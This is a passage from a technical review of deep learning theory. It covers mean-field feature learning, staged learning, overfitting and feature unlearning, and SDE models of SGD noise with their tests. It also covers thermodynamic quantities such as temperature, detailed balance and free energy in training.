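where a(w) is the best output weight for a neuron at w, and λₐ and λ_w set the penalties on the two layers. Neurons therefore move towards input weights that currently deserve a large output weight, while the penalty on |w| holds them back.

For a single-index target in d dimensions, the alignment between the kernel and the target starts at order 1/√d or less, which is about 0.01 when d is 10,000. Takakura and Suzuki prove that training raises it to a level that does not shrink as d grows. Their theorem uses added noise, so convergence is still exponentially slow at low temperature.

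Feature learning can also end in a kernel method. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, show this for infinitely wide networks with several layers, provided training includes weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)|θ|² on the weights. The reason is easiest to see in a network f whose output grows by a factor c^q when all its weights grow by a factor c. At rest, the penalty balances the loss:

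λθ = Σⱼ eⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

where eⱼ is the remaining error on training example j. Scaling also implies θ·∇f(x) = q f(x). Taking the inner product of the first equation with ∇f(x) then gives

f(x) = (1/qλ) Σⱼ eⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

where K is the tangent kernel at the end of training. Without weight decay this argument fails, because the final weights still depend on where they started and the path they took. In an experiment with 5,000 neurons and 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, the adapted kernel reproduced the network's predictions with weight decay but not without it.

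Lauditi and colleagues also compute the adapted kernels from equations for the infinite-width limit, without training a network. These kernels achieved lower test loss than the lazy ones on benchmark data because their measure of similarity between inputs depends on the labels.

### Learning in stages

Networks often learn in bursts, with long plateaus in between. Berthier and colleagues derive this pattern from the mean-field flow for a single-index target. Each neuron has an input weight vector of length 1, and its alignment with the hidden direction is r. In high dimension every neuron starts with r = 0. Split the target and the activation into components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, using polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian (Hermite polynomials), with coefficients φₖ and hₖ. The loss is then

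½ Σₖ (φₖ − hₖ ⟨a rᵏ⟩)²

where ⟨·⟩ is the average over neurons. The network learns the degree-k component when ⟨a rᵏ⟩ reaches φₖ/hₖ.

The output weights learn 1/ε times faster than the input weights, with ε small. They can fit the constant component on their own, in a time of order ε. For the linear component the alignments must grow too. A neuron's alignment grows in proportion to its output weight, at rate h₁φ₁a, while the output weight grows in proportion to the alignment, at rate h₁φ₁r/ε. Together they grow exponentially at rate h₁φ₁/√ε. Their product starts growing from a size of order √ε, so it reaches order one when

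s ≈ √ε log(1/ε) / (4h₁φ₁)

Later components take longer still:

| Component | Time scale | Value for ε = 10⁻⁶ and h₁φ₁ = 1, ignoring other constants |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | 0.000001 |
| Linear | √ε log(1/ε) / (4h₁φ₁) | 0.0035 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | 0.03 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | 0.1 |

None of these times depends on d, which is why stochastic gradient descent needs only order d fresh examples.

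Berthier and colleagues derived the full sequence partly by non-rigorous methods. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, proved the times for the first two components, but found that the next stage is more complicated than the original derivation assumed, because that derivation ignored the components the network had already learned. As the quadratic component begins to emerge, a small fraction of neurons grows strongly while the rest rearrange to preserve the constant and linear parts. This stage can't be described by a single typical neuron, so the theory has to follow the whole distribution.

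The order also depends on the target. If its linear component is missing, for example, the sequence can break down.

### Fresh examples and reused examples

These results on stages concern the population loss, which is the expected error on new examples. The standard mean-field equation assumes a single pass over the data, so it describes descent on this loss, and there is no gap between training loss and test loss to explain.

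If training reuses a fixed set of n examples, the same equation holds with V and U replaced by averages over those examples, and the Wasserstein gradient flow now minimises the training loss. Suppose the labels are pure noise with mean zero and variance 1. The population version of V is then zero everywhere, and the best prediction is zero. But over 10,000 training examples, the average that replaces V differs from zero by about 0.01 for a neuron with responses of typical size 1. A flow on the training loss follows these chance differences and can eventually memorise the noise, so a theorem that it reaches the lowest possible training loss would guarantee overfitting in this case.

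Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, worked out when this happens. They study gradient flow on n noisy examples of a single-index target, with N neurons and d input dimensions, and keep the ratio n/(Nd) fixed as all three grow. In their main example the ratio is 0.3, so there are fewer examples than parameters. Starting from output weights of order one, they find three periods:

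| Time | Output weights | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Both fall together as the network finds the hidden direction |
| Between 1 and N | Grow slowly | Training error falls slowly, and the gap stays small |
| Order N and beyond | Reach order √N | Training error goes to zero, and test error rises |

The size of the output weights explains the delay. A classical bound due to Bartlett caps how well a network can fit noise at a constant multiple of √(d/n) times the average output weight size |a|. With n proportional to Nd, fitting noise of a fixed size therefore requires an average |a| of order √N. Under the mean-field initialisation, the average |a| starts far below this and at first grows at a rate of only order 1/N. Under the lazy initialisation, it starts at order √N, so the network can memorise noise without first finding the hidden direction.

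In the last period the network also loses the direction it had learned. The neurons' alignment with that direction falls to order 1/√N, and the test error approaches that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. In their model, the best time to stop training is at the end of the first period.

The calculation replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Its predictions still matched stochastic gradient descent on real two-layer networks with 200 input dimensions. The proof without this approximation shows only that the gap between training and test error stays small for times much shorter than N^(1/4), where N is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, N^(1/4) is 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts that overfitting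 begins near time 10,000.

Larger networks overfit later in this theory, but doubling the number of neurons also doubles the number of training examples. If the training set stayed fixed while N grew, the infinite-width limit would be the flow on the training loss, and extra width would not keep delaying overfitting. The order of the limits also matters. Letting N go to infinity at a fixed time leaves out the last period, when overfitting occurs, so the population flow never overfits however long it then runs, even though a finite network does if it trains for long enough.

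*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the infinite-width limit with a fixed amount of data describes wide image networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

### Losing a feature without overfitting

Networks can also unlearn features when every example is new. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study stochastic gradient descent with large batches of fresh examples. All neurons start with the same output weight and, in high dimension, with alignment zero, so two numbers, the output weight a and the alignment r, describe the entire network. The alignment first rises quickly, but in some cases it then slowly falls back to zero while a grows without limit.

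This happens because the degree-k part of the output is proportional to a rᵏ. If a grows as r shrinks, a·r can stay at the value that fits the target's linear component while a·r² and all higher terms vanish. This reduces the loss if the activation's low-order nonlinear components are absent from the target or have the opposite sign. Imai and colleagues prove that unlearning occurs under conditions of this kind when the starting output weight is large enough. In their two simulated cases, the alignment decays like s^(−1/4) and s^(−1/3), so it halves each time the training time s grows by a factor of 16 or 8, respectively.

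The test loss keeps falling but levels off at the value for lazy training. In this setting, therefore, a falling population loss does not guarantee that the network keeps its features. The result relies on an unusually uniform start, in which the distribution over a and r is a single point. The coverage condition in Chizat and Bach's theorem rules out such a start. Simulations with 500 and 1,000 neurons showed the same gradual loss of alignment over 10,000 steps.

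### What the equation takes as given

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and includes initialisation in the learning rule. The flow is a continuous version of the update rule. Most of what determines generalisation enters through V, U and the starting distribution, which the equation does not specify.

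The data must contain a structure that the neurons can find. The number of examples needed falls from order d^ℓ to order d because the labels depend on one direction, and turning the neurons would gain little if all d directions mattered equally. The architecture must also be able to express that structure. Berthier and colleagues show that if the activation in their network has no component of degree k, the output never contains one, and no amount of training removes the corresponding part of the error. The starting distribution determines whether the network finds the structure before it fits the noise. With the same data, architecture and loss, output weights of order one lead to feature learning first, whereas weights of order √N can lead straight to memorisation. Minibatch noise can add a preference for sparse features that noise-free flow lacks.

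## Gradient noise and the distribution over training runs

Most theory about how minibatch noise shapes the run distribution (the distribution of a network's weights over repeated training runs) relies on the SDE approximation, so the accuracy of that approximation matters a great deal.

### Matching a single step

Let g be the gradient from a random minibatch, with mean ∇L(θ) and covariance Σ(θ). One SGD step moves the weights by −ηg. From a given θ, this move has mean −η∇L(θ) and covariance η²Σ(θ).

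Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, look for a stochastic equation that makes the same move, on average and in covariance, over a time η. An equation with drift b and noise √η σ dW moves the weights by about ηb on average. Brownian motion has variance η over a time η, so the covariance of the move is about η²σσᵀ. The two match if b = −∇L and σσᵀ = Σ, which gives

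dθ = −∇L(θ) ds + √η Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

If a minibatch contains B independently drawn examples, Σ is 1/B times the covariance of single-example gradients. The noise then depends on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B. Doubling both leaves the equation unchanged, which is the reasoning behind the linear scaling rule of increasing the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

The corresponding Fokker–Planck equation for the run distribution ρ is

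∂ρ/∂s = ∇·[ρ∇L + (η/2) ∇·(Σρ)]

where the inner divergence acts on each column of the matrix. As a continuity equation, it has velocity

v = −∇L − (η/2) ∇·Σ − (η/2) Σ∇log ρ

The middle term appears only when the noise varies with the parameters, and in one dimension it pushes probability mass from noisy regions towards less noisy ones. The last term spreads the runs out, but only in directions that have noise. If the noise has the same variance everywhere and in every direction, the equation becomes the constant-temperature equation, with T equal to η/2 times that variance.

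### What the approximation promises

SGD gets its randomness from the choice of examples, while the SDE gets its randomness from an unrelated Brownian motion. Individual paths therefore need not match, and Li, Tai and E compare averages over runs instead. Fix a training time S and take any sufficiently smooth function f of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial. The SDE is a weak approximation of order 1 if

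|E f(θₖ) − E f(θ(kη))| ≤ Cη for every step k up to S/η

where C may depend on f and S but not on η.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Take one weight with loss θ²/2 that starts at 1, and let the gradient noise have variance 1. The average of θ² at s = 1 is then:

| Learning rate | SGD | SDE | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1678 | 0.1786 | 0.1353 |
| 0.01 | 0.1383 | 0.1397 | 0.1353 |
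| 0.001 | 0.1356 | 0.1358 | 0.1353 |

The error of the SDE shrinks roughly in proportion to η, but so does the error of gradient flow, which has no noise. The noise changes the average only by an amount of order η, so leaving it out adds an error of an order the theorem already allows. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (Perko, 2025) cites a general proof that gradient flow is also a first-order approximation of SGD, and shows that noise that varies with position is not always a better choice than constant noise.

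Justifying the noise term therefore requires quantities that gradient flow gets badly wrong, such as the variance between runs. In the example with η = 0.1, this variance is 0.046 under SGD, 0.043 under the SDE and zero under gradient flow.

The constant C may also be very large. Li, Tai and E let it depend on the number of weights, and *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) notes that a standard textbook bound for discretised SDEs has the same problem, because it treats the dimension as a constant. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) concludes that the proof needs an unrealistically small learning rate. The SDE's accuracy at ordinary learning rates therefore has to be tested.

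### Noise has a direction and a place

Real gradient noise is far from uniform. Under squared error, the gradient from example i is the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) use this in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* to rewrite SGD exactly as full-batch gradient descent with random errors added to the labels. These errors have mean zero, and their average squared size is proportional to the training loss, so the noise disappears as the network comes to fit every example.

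The noise also lies in the span of the gradients of the outputs on the training examples. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, 2025) point out that the noise covariance matrix has rank at most n − 1 for n examples. A network with ten million weights and 50,000 training examples has noise in fewer than 50,000 directions at any moment. The Fokker–Planck equation moves probability along the remaining directions but does not diffuse it.

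For this mixture of transport and diffusion, Barbieri and colleagues prove that when η/B is small, runs that start in the bowl around a local minimum first gather near the minimum, even if it is a poor one. Noise can later drive them out, and the average escape time has an upper bound as long as there is noise in at least one fixed direction throughout the region.

However, their bounds are very far apart. Consider a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions, with η = 0.1, B = 100, and both the steepest slope and the single-example noise variance equal to 1. For a run that starts at the centre, the lower bound on the average escape time is 100 units and the upper bound is about 10⁶⁹⁴⁹. The theorem shows that escape happens eventually, but it doesn't establish whether it happens during training.

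The shape of the noise also affects whether the distribution follows steepest descent. When the loss is a quadratic bowl and the noise acts in every direction without varying by position, the distribution follows steepest descent on a free energy only if the axes of the noise line up with the axes of the bowl, even if we measure distance differently in noisy and quiet directions. Without that alignment, the runs keep circulating after their distribution has stopped changing.

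### How noise can favour sparse features

Noise proportional to a weight tends to shrink that weight. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over runs stays constant, but one step up and one step down together multiply the weight by 0.99. After a thousand steps, a typical run has less than 1% of its starting weight, while a few runs with very large weights keep the average constant. The weight fades unless it is needed to fit the data, in which case the gradient pushes it back up.

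Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that SGD simplifies the features of neural networks in a similar way. With a large learning rate, the loss often stops falling because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley. The loss then stays high enough to keep the noise strong, and the weights drift slowly along the valley. In their experiments with DenseNets, a type of deep image network, the share of distinct, active features in a late layer was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with large ones. In a basic setup on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from about 60% to 35%. They leave open whether the sparser features cause the better accuracy.

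To separate the effect of noise from that of large steps, they also simulated the SDE on small linear and ReLU networks, with steps a tenth as large as SGD's, and ran gradient flow for comparison. The SDE reproduced the simplification seen under SGD, and gradient flow showed none of it. This is good evidence that noise contributes to the simplification even without large steps.

The simulation is weaker evidence that the SDE predicts SGD quantitatively, because it took its noise level from the loss recorded in the SGD run, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned for each problem. They left out deep networks because the calculation required too much computation.

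### Using the same examples again

The derivation assumes that every minibatch is an independent draw. In practice, training usually goes through the whole dataset in a random order, reshuffles it and starts again. If the first half of the examples in a pass push a weight too far one way, the rest tend to push it back.

Two examples are enough to see the effect. Suppose their gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, so the average loss is lowest at θ = 0. With η = 0.1 and independent draws, the weight settles into a distribution with standard deviation 0.23. If every pass instead uses both examples in random order, the standard deviation is about 0.10 in the middle of a pass and 0.017 at the end.

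Perko points out that repeated passes also break the Markov property, which Brownian motion and the Fokker–Planck equation both require. A run's next move depends on which examples it has already used, as well as on its current weights. His replacement has two parts:

- A constant push represents the difference between this training set and the population it came from.
- A random path returns to zero at the end of each pass, because by then every example has had its turn.

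For a strongly convex loss and a learning rate that falls like s^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, Perko proves that the solution converges to a random point. In linear regression, this point has the same mean and covariance as the ordinary least-squares estimate, which also varies from one training set to another. The distance to this point shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, up to a logarithmic factor. With independent noise, the spread would shrink only in proportion to the square root of the learning rate.

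The theorem is about the equation, which Perko presents as a heuristic model of SGD. Still, it suggests that the usual SDE overestimates how far runs spread when they train for many passes over the data. This matters less for large language models that see most of their data only once.

### The dispute over heavy tails

The SDE also treats gradient noise as Gaussian. This approximation can hold even if individual minibatch errors aren't Gaussian, because the sum of many small independent errors is nearly Gaussian as long as their variance is finite. But it can fail when a few rare examples dominate the noise.

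Suppose one example in a thousand has gradient 1,000 and the rest have gradient zero. With B = 1 and η = 0.001, each rare example moves the weight by one unit, and about one of them arrives per unit of time. After one unit of time, the weight has not moved in 37% of runs. The matching SDE, which has Gaussian noise, instead moves the weight the wrong way in about 16% of runs, which SGD never does here. Raising B and η together by a factor of ten changes nothing, because the step is ten times larger but the gradient is averaged over ten times as many examples, so each rare example still moves the weight by one unit. The linear scaling rule therefore works here even though the SDE is wrong, so the rule's success does not prove the SDE correct. Li, Malladi and Arora give a similar example.

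In 2019 Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a Gaussian. Others then modelled SGD with Lévy processes, which can jump. If these models were right, the distribution over training runs would no longer obey a continuity equation with a finite velocity. The same is true of the neuron distribution when dropout makes neurons jump.

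Li, Malladi and Arora replied that the 2019 measurement could make a Gaussian distribution appear non-Gaussian. The method was meant for single numbers, but a gradient is a vector. If one pools the coordinates of a Gaussian vector, for instance, the histogram can look heavy-tailed just because some coordinates vary much more than others.

They also compared three ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10. SGD with batches of 125 reached 89.4% test accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent reached 89.3% with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance and 75.5% without noise. All three used the same learning rates, so the comparison separates the effect of the noise's shape from that of the step size. Heavy tails were therefore not needed for good accuracy on this task, though SGD's noise might still have had them.

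In 2022 Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, called the question open, partly because the higher moments of a distribution are hard to estimate from samples. In a more recent model, the answer depends on batch size. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, use a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution for the gradient of one example and a Gaussian for the average of a batch. For a finite training set and fixed weights, the noise takes only finitely many values, so its variance can't be infinite. It is more useful to ask whether rare large gradients still matter after averaging over a batch and a realistic number of steps.

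### Simulating the SDE to test it

The obvious test is to solve the SDE for a real network and compare the result with SGD. But computing the full gradient and its noise covariance at many tiny steps takes too much computation. Li, Malladi and Arora avoided this in 2021 with an algorithm called SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient), which uses only ordinary minibatches.

SVAG divides the learning rate by a number l and takes l times as many steps. Smaller steps would normally mean less noise, so it also amplifies the noise. At each step it draws two independent minibatch gradients, g₁ and g₂, and uses

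½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g₂

For l = 5 this is 2g₁ − g₂. Its mean is still the true gradient, but its variance is 4 + 1 = 5 times as large, which keeps the SDE the same. For l = 1 the method is plain SGD, and as l grows it converges to the SDE with the original η in its noise term. If training curves barely change as l increases, the SDE describes them well.

They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes. With a batch of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for l from 1 to 32 nearly coincided. With a batch of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, which should be equivalent under the linear scaling rule, the curves converged to a different curve from SGD's.

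They had predicted this failure with an argument about normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. In such a network, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. A step along the tangent to a circle ends slightly outside the circle, and by Pythagoras it adds η²|g|² to the squared length of the weights. On average,

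E|g|² = G + N

where G is the squared length of the true gradient and N is the total variance of the noise. The SDE includes N but misses G, because infinitely small steps along the true gradient stay on the circle. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, balances this growth. If G is larger than N, SGD and the SDE settle at weight lengths or other basic statistics that differ substantially. More precisely, at least one of the squared weight length, the squared gradient and the noise variance must then differ by more than a factor of √2.

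A larger batch reduces N, so the scaling rule must eventually fail too. If a small-batch run has N/G = 15, then under the corresponding condition the two runs cannot agree within a factor of √2 once the batch grows more than 32-fold. Li, Malladi and Arora used small-batch runs to predict where test error would rise for three image networks, and the predictions were close. They chose the tolerance of √2 because it worked well in their experiments, so the exact threshold was partly fitted to the results.

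Malladi and colleagues extended the method to Adam and RMSprop, optimizers that divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, the noise's size σ determines this estimate. After k steps, a weight has drifted by about kη/σ times the true gradient and has variance kη². A batch κ times larger divides σ by √κ. Keeping the drift and variance the same then requires multiplying η by √κ and dividing the number of steps by κ. Adam's running averages also need adjusting. They are part of the optimizer's state, so Adam's SDE describes a distribution over the averages as well as the weights.

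Under this square-root rule, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by at most three percentage points across two networks and both optimizers. In larger tests on ImageNet and language models, the differences were at most 1.5 points of accuracy or 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The SVAG version of Adam with l up to 8 also matched ordinary Adam in accuracy, gradient size and noise variance when training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10.

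These experiments are strong evidence that the SDE captures the usual training curves at moderate batch sizes. But they test only a few averages, and two distributions of weights with the same mean accuracy and gradient size can still differ in almost every other respect.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Testing of SDE models of optimizers remains uneven. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that most papers using these models either include no experiments or use artificial losses. Its own tests cover several deep networks and datasets.

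*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares the SDE with an exact calculation and a simulation of SGD, and all three give almost the same final loss. But the model is simplified, with independent coordinates much like the single-weight example above. The check therefore confirms that the steps are small enough for the SDE to be accurate in this model, but doesn't test whether networks behave this way.

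*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) provides a more demanding test of the SDE approximation, using networks that learn their target one component, or mode, at a time. The SDE predicts that the noise in each mode peaks during learning and fades once the network has learned that mode, and experiments show the same pattern. However, the distribution at the end of training is wider than predicted. Simulating the SDE with finer steps narrows the distribution, which the paper treats as weak evidence that finite steps cause the mismatch.

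Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues apply SDEs to private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds Gaussian noise to every gradient. They predict that, with other settings fixed, halving the privacy budget (a stricter guarantee) quadruples the final excess loss of private SGD but only doubles it for a method that uses just the sign of each gradient coordinate. Experiments on a quadratic loss and with logistic regression on two text datasets matched the predicted scaling. Because the added noise is Gaussian and covers every direction, private training meets two assumptions that ordinary SGD may violate.

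### What repeated runs reveal

Training many networks with different seeds samples the run distribution directly. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues released 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across most seeds, with a few outlier runs. For image classifiers, Keller Jordan found in *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) that accuracy varies noticeably between runs on a fixed test set but very little on the wider population of images. Much of a good seed's advantage on the test set therefore does not carry over to new images.

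Such studies show how behaviour varies but reveal much less about the distribution of weights. The weights from ten runs of a model with 410 million weights vary around their average in at most nine directions. No practical number of runs would be enough to estimate the density in the Fokker–Planck equation.

Reordering neurons makes the problem worse. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes. A layer of 800 neurons has 800! orderings, or about 10¹⁹⁷⁷. SGD applies the same update rule to each neuron, so if the neurons start as independent draws from the same distribution, the distribution over runs remains symmetric under every reordering.

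The mean and variance across runs can then be misleading. Suppose a network needs one neuron with weight 1 and another with weight −1. Half the runs end at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0), a network that has learned nothing. The two solutions are also about 2.8 units apart, although they compute the same function, so a large variance between runs may reflect only the order of the neurons.

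For two-layer networks, the Wasserstein distance W2 between the neuron distributions of two runs avoids this problem, because it matches neurons by their parameter values and ignores their order. Symmetry also means that the distribution of any one neuron over many runs is the same as the neuron distribution within a run, averaged over runs. When propagation of chaos holds, the neuron distribution of a wide network therefore describes the run distribution well, at least for a few neurons at a time.

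Deep networks are harder to align because reordering one layer's neurons changes the weights that enter the next layer. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues found reorderings of independently trained, very wide image networks for which the loss did not rise along the straight line between their weights. ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Comparing outputs avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure how the weights are distributed.

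### Learning the flow from saved weights

Another approach is to learn a velocity field from recorded training runs. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* trains a second network to carry random starting weights to trained ones. In the simplest version, the paths are straight lines between the two. Other versions also use weights saved during training, either by connecting them or by fitting a potential whose slope drives the motion.

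The table gives the best test accuracy (%) of small image networks from each method:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Straight paths | Paths through three saved stages | Fitted potential, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.93 | 98.52 | 98.62 | 98.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.38 | 62.52 | 63.34 | 63.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.62 | 25.31 | 24.53 | 24.97 |
| STL-10 | 53.88 | 53.49 | 53.53 | 53.21 |

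The learned flows produce working networks, but straight paths do about as well as paths that use real training history. Good final weights are therefore not evidence that a flow has recovered the path of training, since many velocity fields can connect the same two distributions.

The generated weights also make good starting points for training. On CIFAR-10, networks that started from one method's weights reached 56.7% accuracy after 20 passes through the data, compared with 51.4% from a random start. However, the method had learned from networks already trained for ten passes. Networks with a random start reached 56.1% after 30 passes, so most of the advantage is equivalent to skipping the first ten passes.

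Best accuracy also does not measure spread. A generator that always returned the same good network would score well in the table without reproducing the distribution over training runs. A proper test would align the networks' neurons, then compare the variation among generated networks with the variation among networks from fresh training runs.

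## Temperature, free energy and entropy production in training

With a fixed learning rate, the training loss usually falls and then hovers around a level that tends to be higher for larger learning rates. A gas in a closed box likewise settles into a steady state while its molecules keep moving, and physicists describe that state with a temperature and a free energy. Several groups have applied the same quantities to the run distribution. This works fully if the gradient noise is uniform, but only partly with minibatch noise.

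### A steady state need not be an equilibrium

A run distribution is stationary once it has stopped changing. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) gives a simple check. If the average squared length of the weights is constant, a step of −ηg must leave it the same on average, which requires

E[θ·g] = (η/2) E|g|²

where g is the minibatch gradient. Practitioners can record both averages during training. In the paper's experiments, the two took longer to agree when the learning rate was smaller.

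Thermal equilibrium is a stronger condition. Between any two regions of weight space, as many runs must cross in one direction as in the other, so a film of the runs would look the same played backwards. This property is called detailed balance. With uniform noise, the Fokker–Planck equation moves probability with velocity −∇(L + T log ρ), and detailed balance means that this velocity is zero everywhere. L + T log ρ is then constant, so

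ρ(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T)

This is the Gibbs distribution, which *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) also derives for any force that is the gradient of a potential. At a temperature of 0.1, the density at a weight vector with loss 0.2 is about 2.7 times the density at one with loss 0.3, wherever the two vectors are in parameter space.

A Gibbs distribution exists only if e^(−L/T) has a finite integral. In a ReLU network without weight decay or some other restriction on the weights, the integral diverges, so the network has no equilibrium. This happens because the rescaling symmetry between incoming and outgoing weights lets some weights grow without bound while the loss stays the same.

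### Minibatch noise and persistent currents

Take two weights with loss L = (θ₁² + 3θ₂²)/2, and let the noise be the same at every point. The steady state depends on how the noise acts on the two weights:

| Noise | Settled distribution | Net flow |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal strength | Gibbs distribution at temperature T | None |
| Independent, stronger in one weight | Gaussian with a different temperature for each weight | None |
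| Equal strength, correlation 0.5 | Tilted Gaussian, not a Gibbs distribution of L | Circulation around the minimum |

With correlated noise, the settled variances are T and T/3, as in the Gibbs distribution, but the weights also have a covariance of T/4. At θ = (1, 0), probability moves along a contour of equal density with velocity (−0.23, −0.31). The density therefore stays the same while the runs keep circulating, on average about once every 13 units of intrinsic time. Lowering the temperature brings the runs closer to the minimum but doesn't slow the rotation.

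Uneven noise therefore causes currents only if its axes differ from those of the bowl. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, Itin (2026) proves a version of this rule for a local model of SGD with finite steps. In that model, the steady state is reversible exactly when suitably transformed curvature and noise matrices commute, meaning that they have the same axes.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, study the general case within the SDE approximation. They assume that a unique settled distribution ρ* exists and define an implicit potential Φ = −(η/2B) log ρ*, where B is the batch size. The run distribution then steadily lowers

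F(ρ) = E[Φ] − (η/2B) H(ρ)

where H is the entropy. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every point. Otherwise SGD spends most of its time where Φ is low, and these places need not be minima of the loss. By itself this predicts little, because any settled distribution defines a Φ in the same way. A prediction requires working out Φ from the loss and the noise. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) does so for linear regression, and finds both a modified loss and the oscillating currents that Chaudhari and Soatto predicted.

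Chaudhari and Soatto also looked for these effects in small image networks. The rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3–2% of the number of weights, so the noise was far from isotropic. They then trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes and discarded the first 1,000. Brownian motion around a minimum would give a flat frequency spectrum of weight changes, but they found slow components and correlations over long delays. However, runs at equilibrium in a shallow valley also stay correlated for a long time. The full gradient also shrank by about a factor of three over the run, so the network may not have settled. The evidence for closed loops is only suggestive, because neither measurement compares the path with its reverse.

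Itin makes that comparison by measuring how the curvature changes along each step. Swapping the weight vectors before and after a step reverses the sign of this change, so its average would be zero if forward and reverse steps were equally common. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, he found that they were not equally common over the periods measured. This is direct evidence of irreversibility, but it does not identify the cause. The networks were trained with momentum, the runs may still have been drifting, and finite steps can break the symmetry even when the underlying diffusion is reversible.

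Some researchers think the currents are useful. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports the argument that the currents stop a network from freezing in isolated regions of weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto suggest that the currents help networks generalise, because small batches and high learning rates strengthen them and often improve test accuracy. But the same settings also strengthen ordinary diffusion, so this correlation doesn't show that the currents cause the improvement.

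### Measuring a temperature from loss and entropy

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) try to measure a temperature without assuming one. They hypothesise that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights and T rises with the learning rate.

They trained convolutional networks with 8 and 64 channels on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, with independently drawn batches of 128 images. Because these networks had normalisation layers, the length of the weight vector affected only how much each step changed its direction. They therefore moved the weights back onto a sphere of fixed radius after every step, which kept the effective learning rate constant.

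After training had settled, they estimated the entropy from 1,000 weight vectors taken along the run. The estimator connects each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours and adds up the distances, so more widely spread weights give a higher entropy. It determines the entropy only up to an unknown constant, but only differences in entropy matter here. If the settled state at one learning rate minimises U − TS among all the measured states, then T must equal the slope dU/dS at that state.

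In the 8-channel network, loss, entropy and temperature all rose with the learning rate. These results exclude the smallest rates, at which training had not settled, and the largest, at which entropy had reached its maximum. The 64-channel network behaved similarly at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling during training, and the slope dU/dS, now measured over the course of the run, fell towards zero.

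The proposed explanation is that a large network can fit every training image, which removes the noise. A small network has to trade error on some images against error on others, so the gradients from different images still differ at the best weights.

Sadrtdinov and Klimov's group illustrate this with a point moving on a sphere, where each training example is fitted by the points on one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD converges to a crossing point. A third circle generally doesn't pass through that point, so with three it keeps wandering. The real 64-channel network was less clear-cut. Its minibatch gradients shrank only as the 0.78th power of the full gradient, whereas theory predicts a power of 1 for a network that can fit every training example. With fewer training images, the power approached 1.

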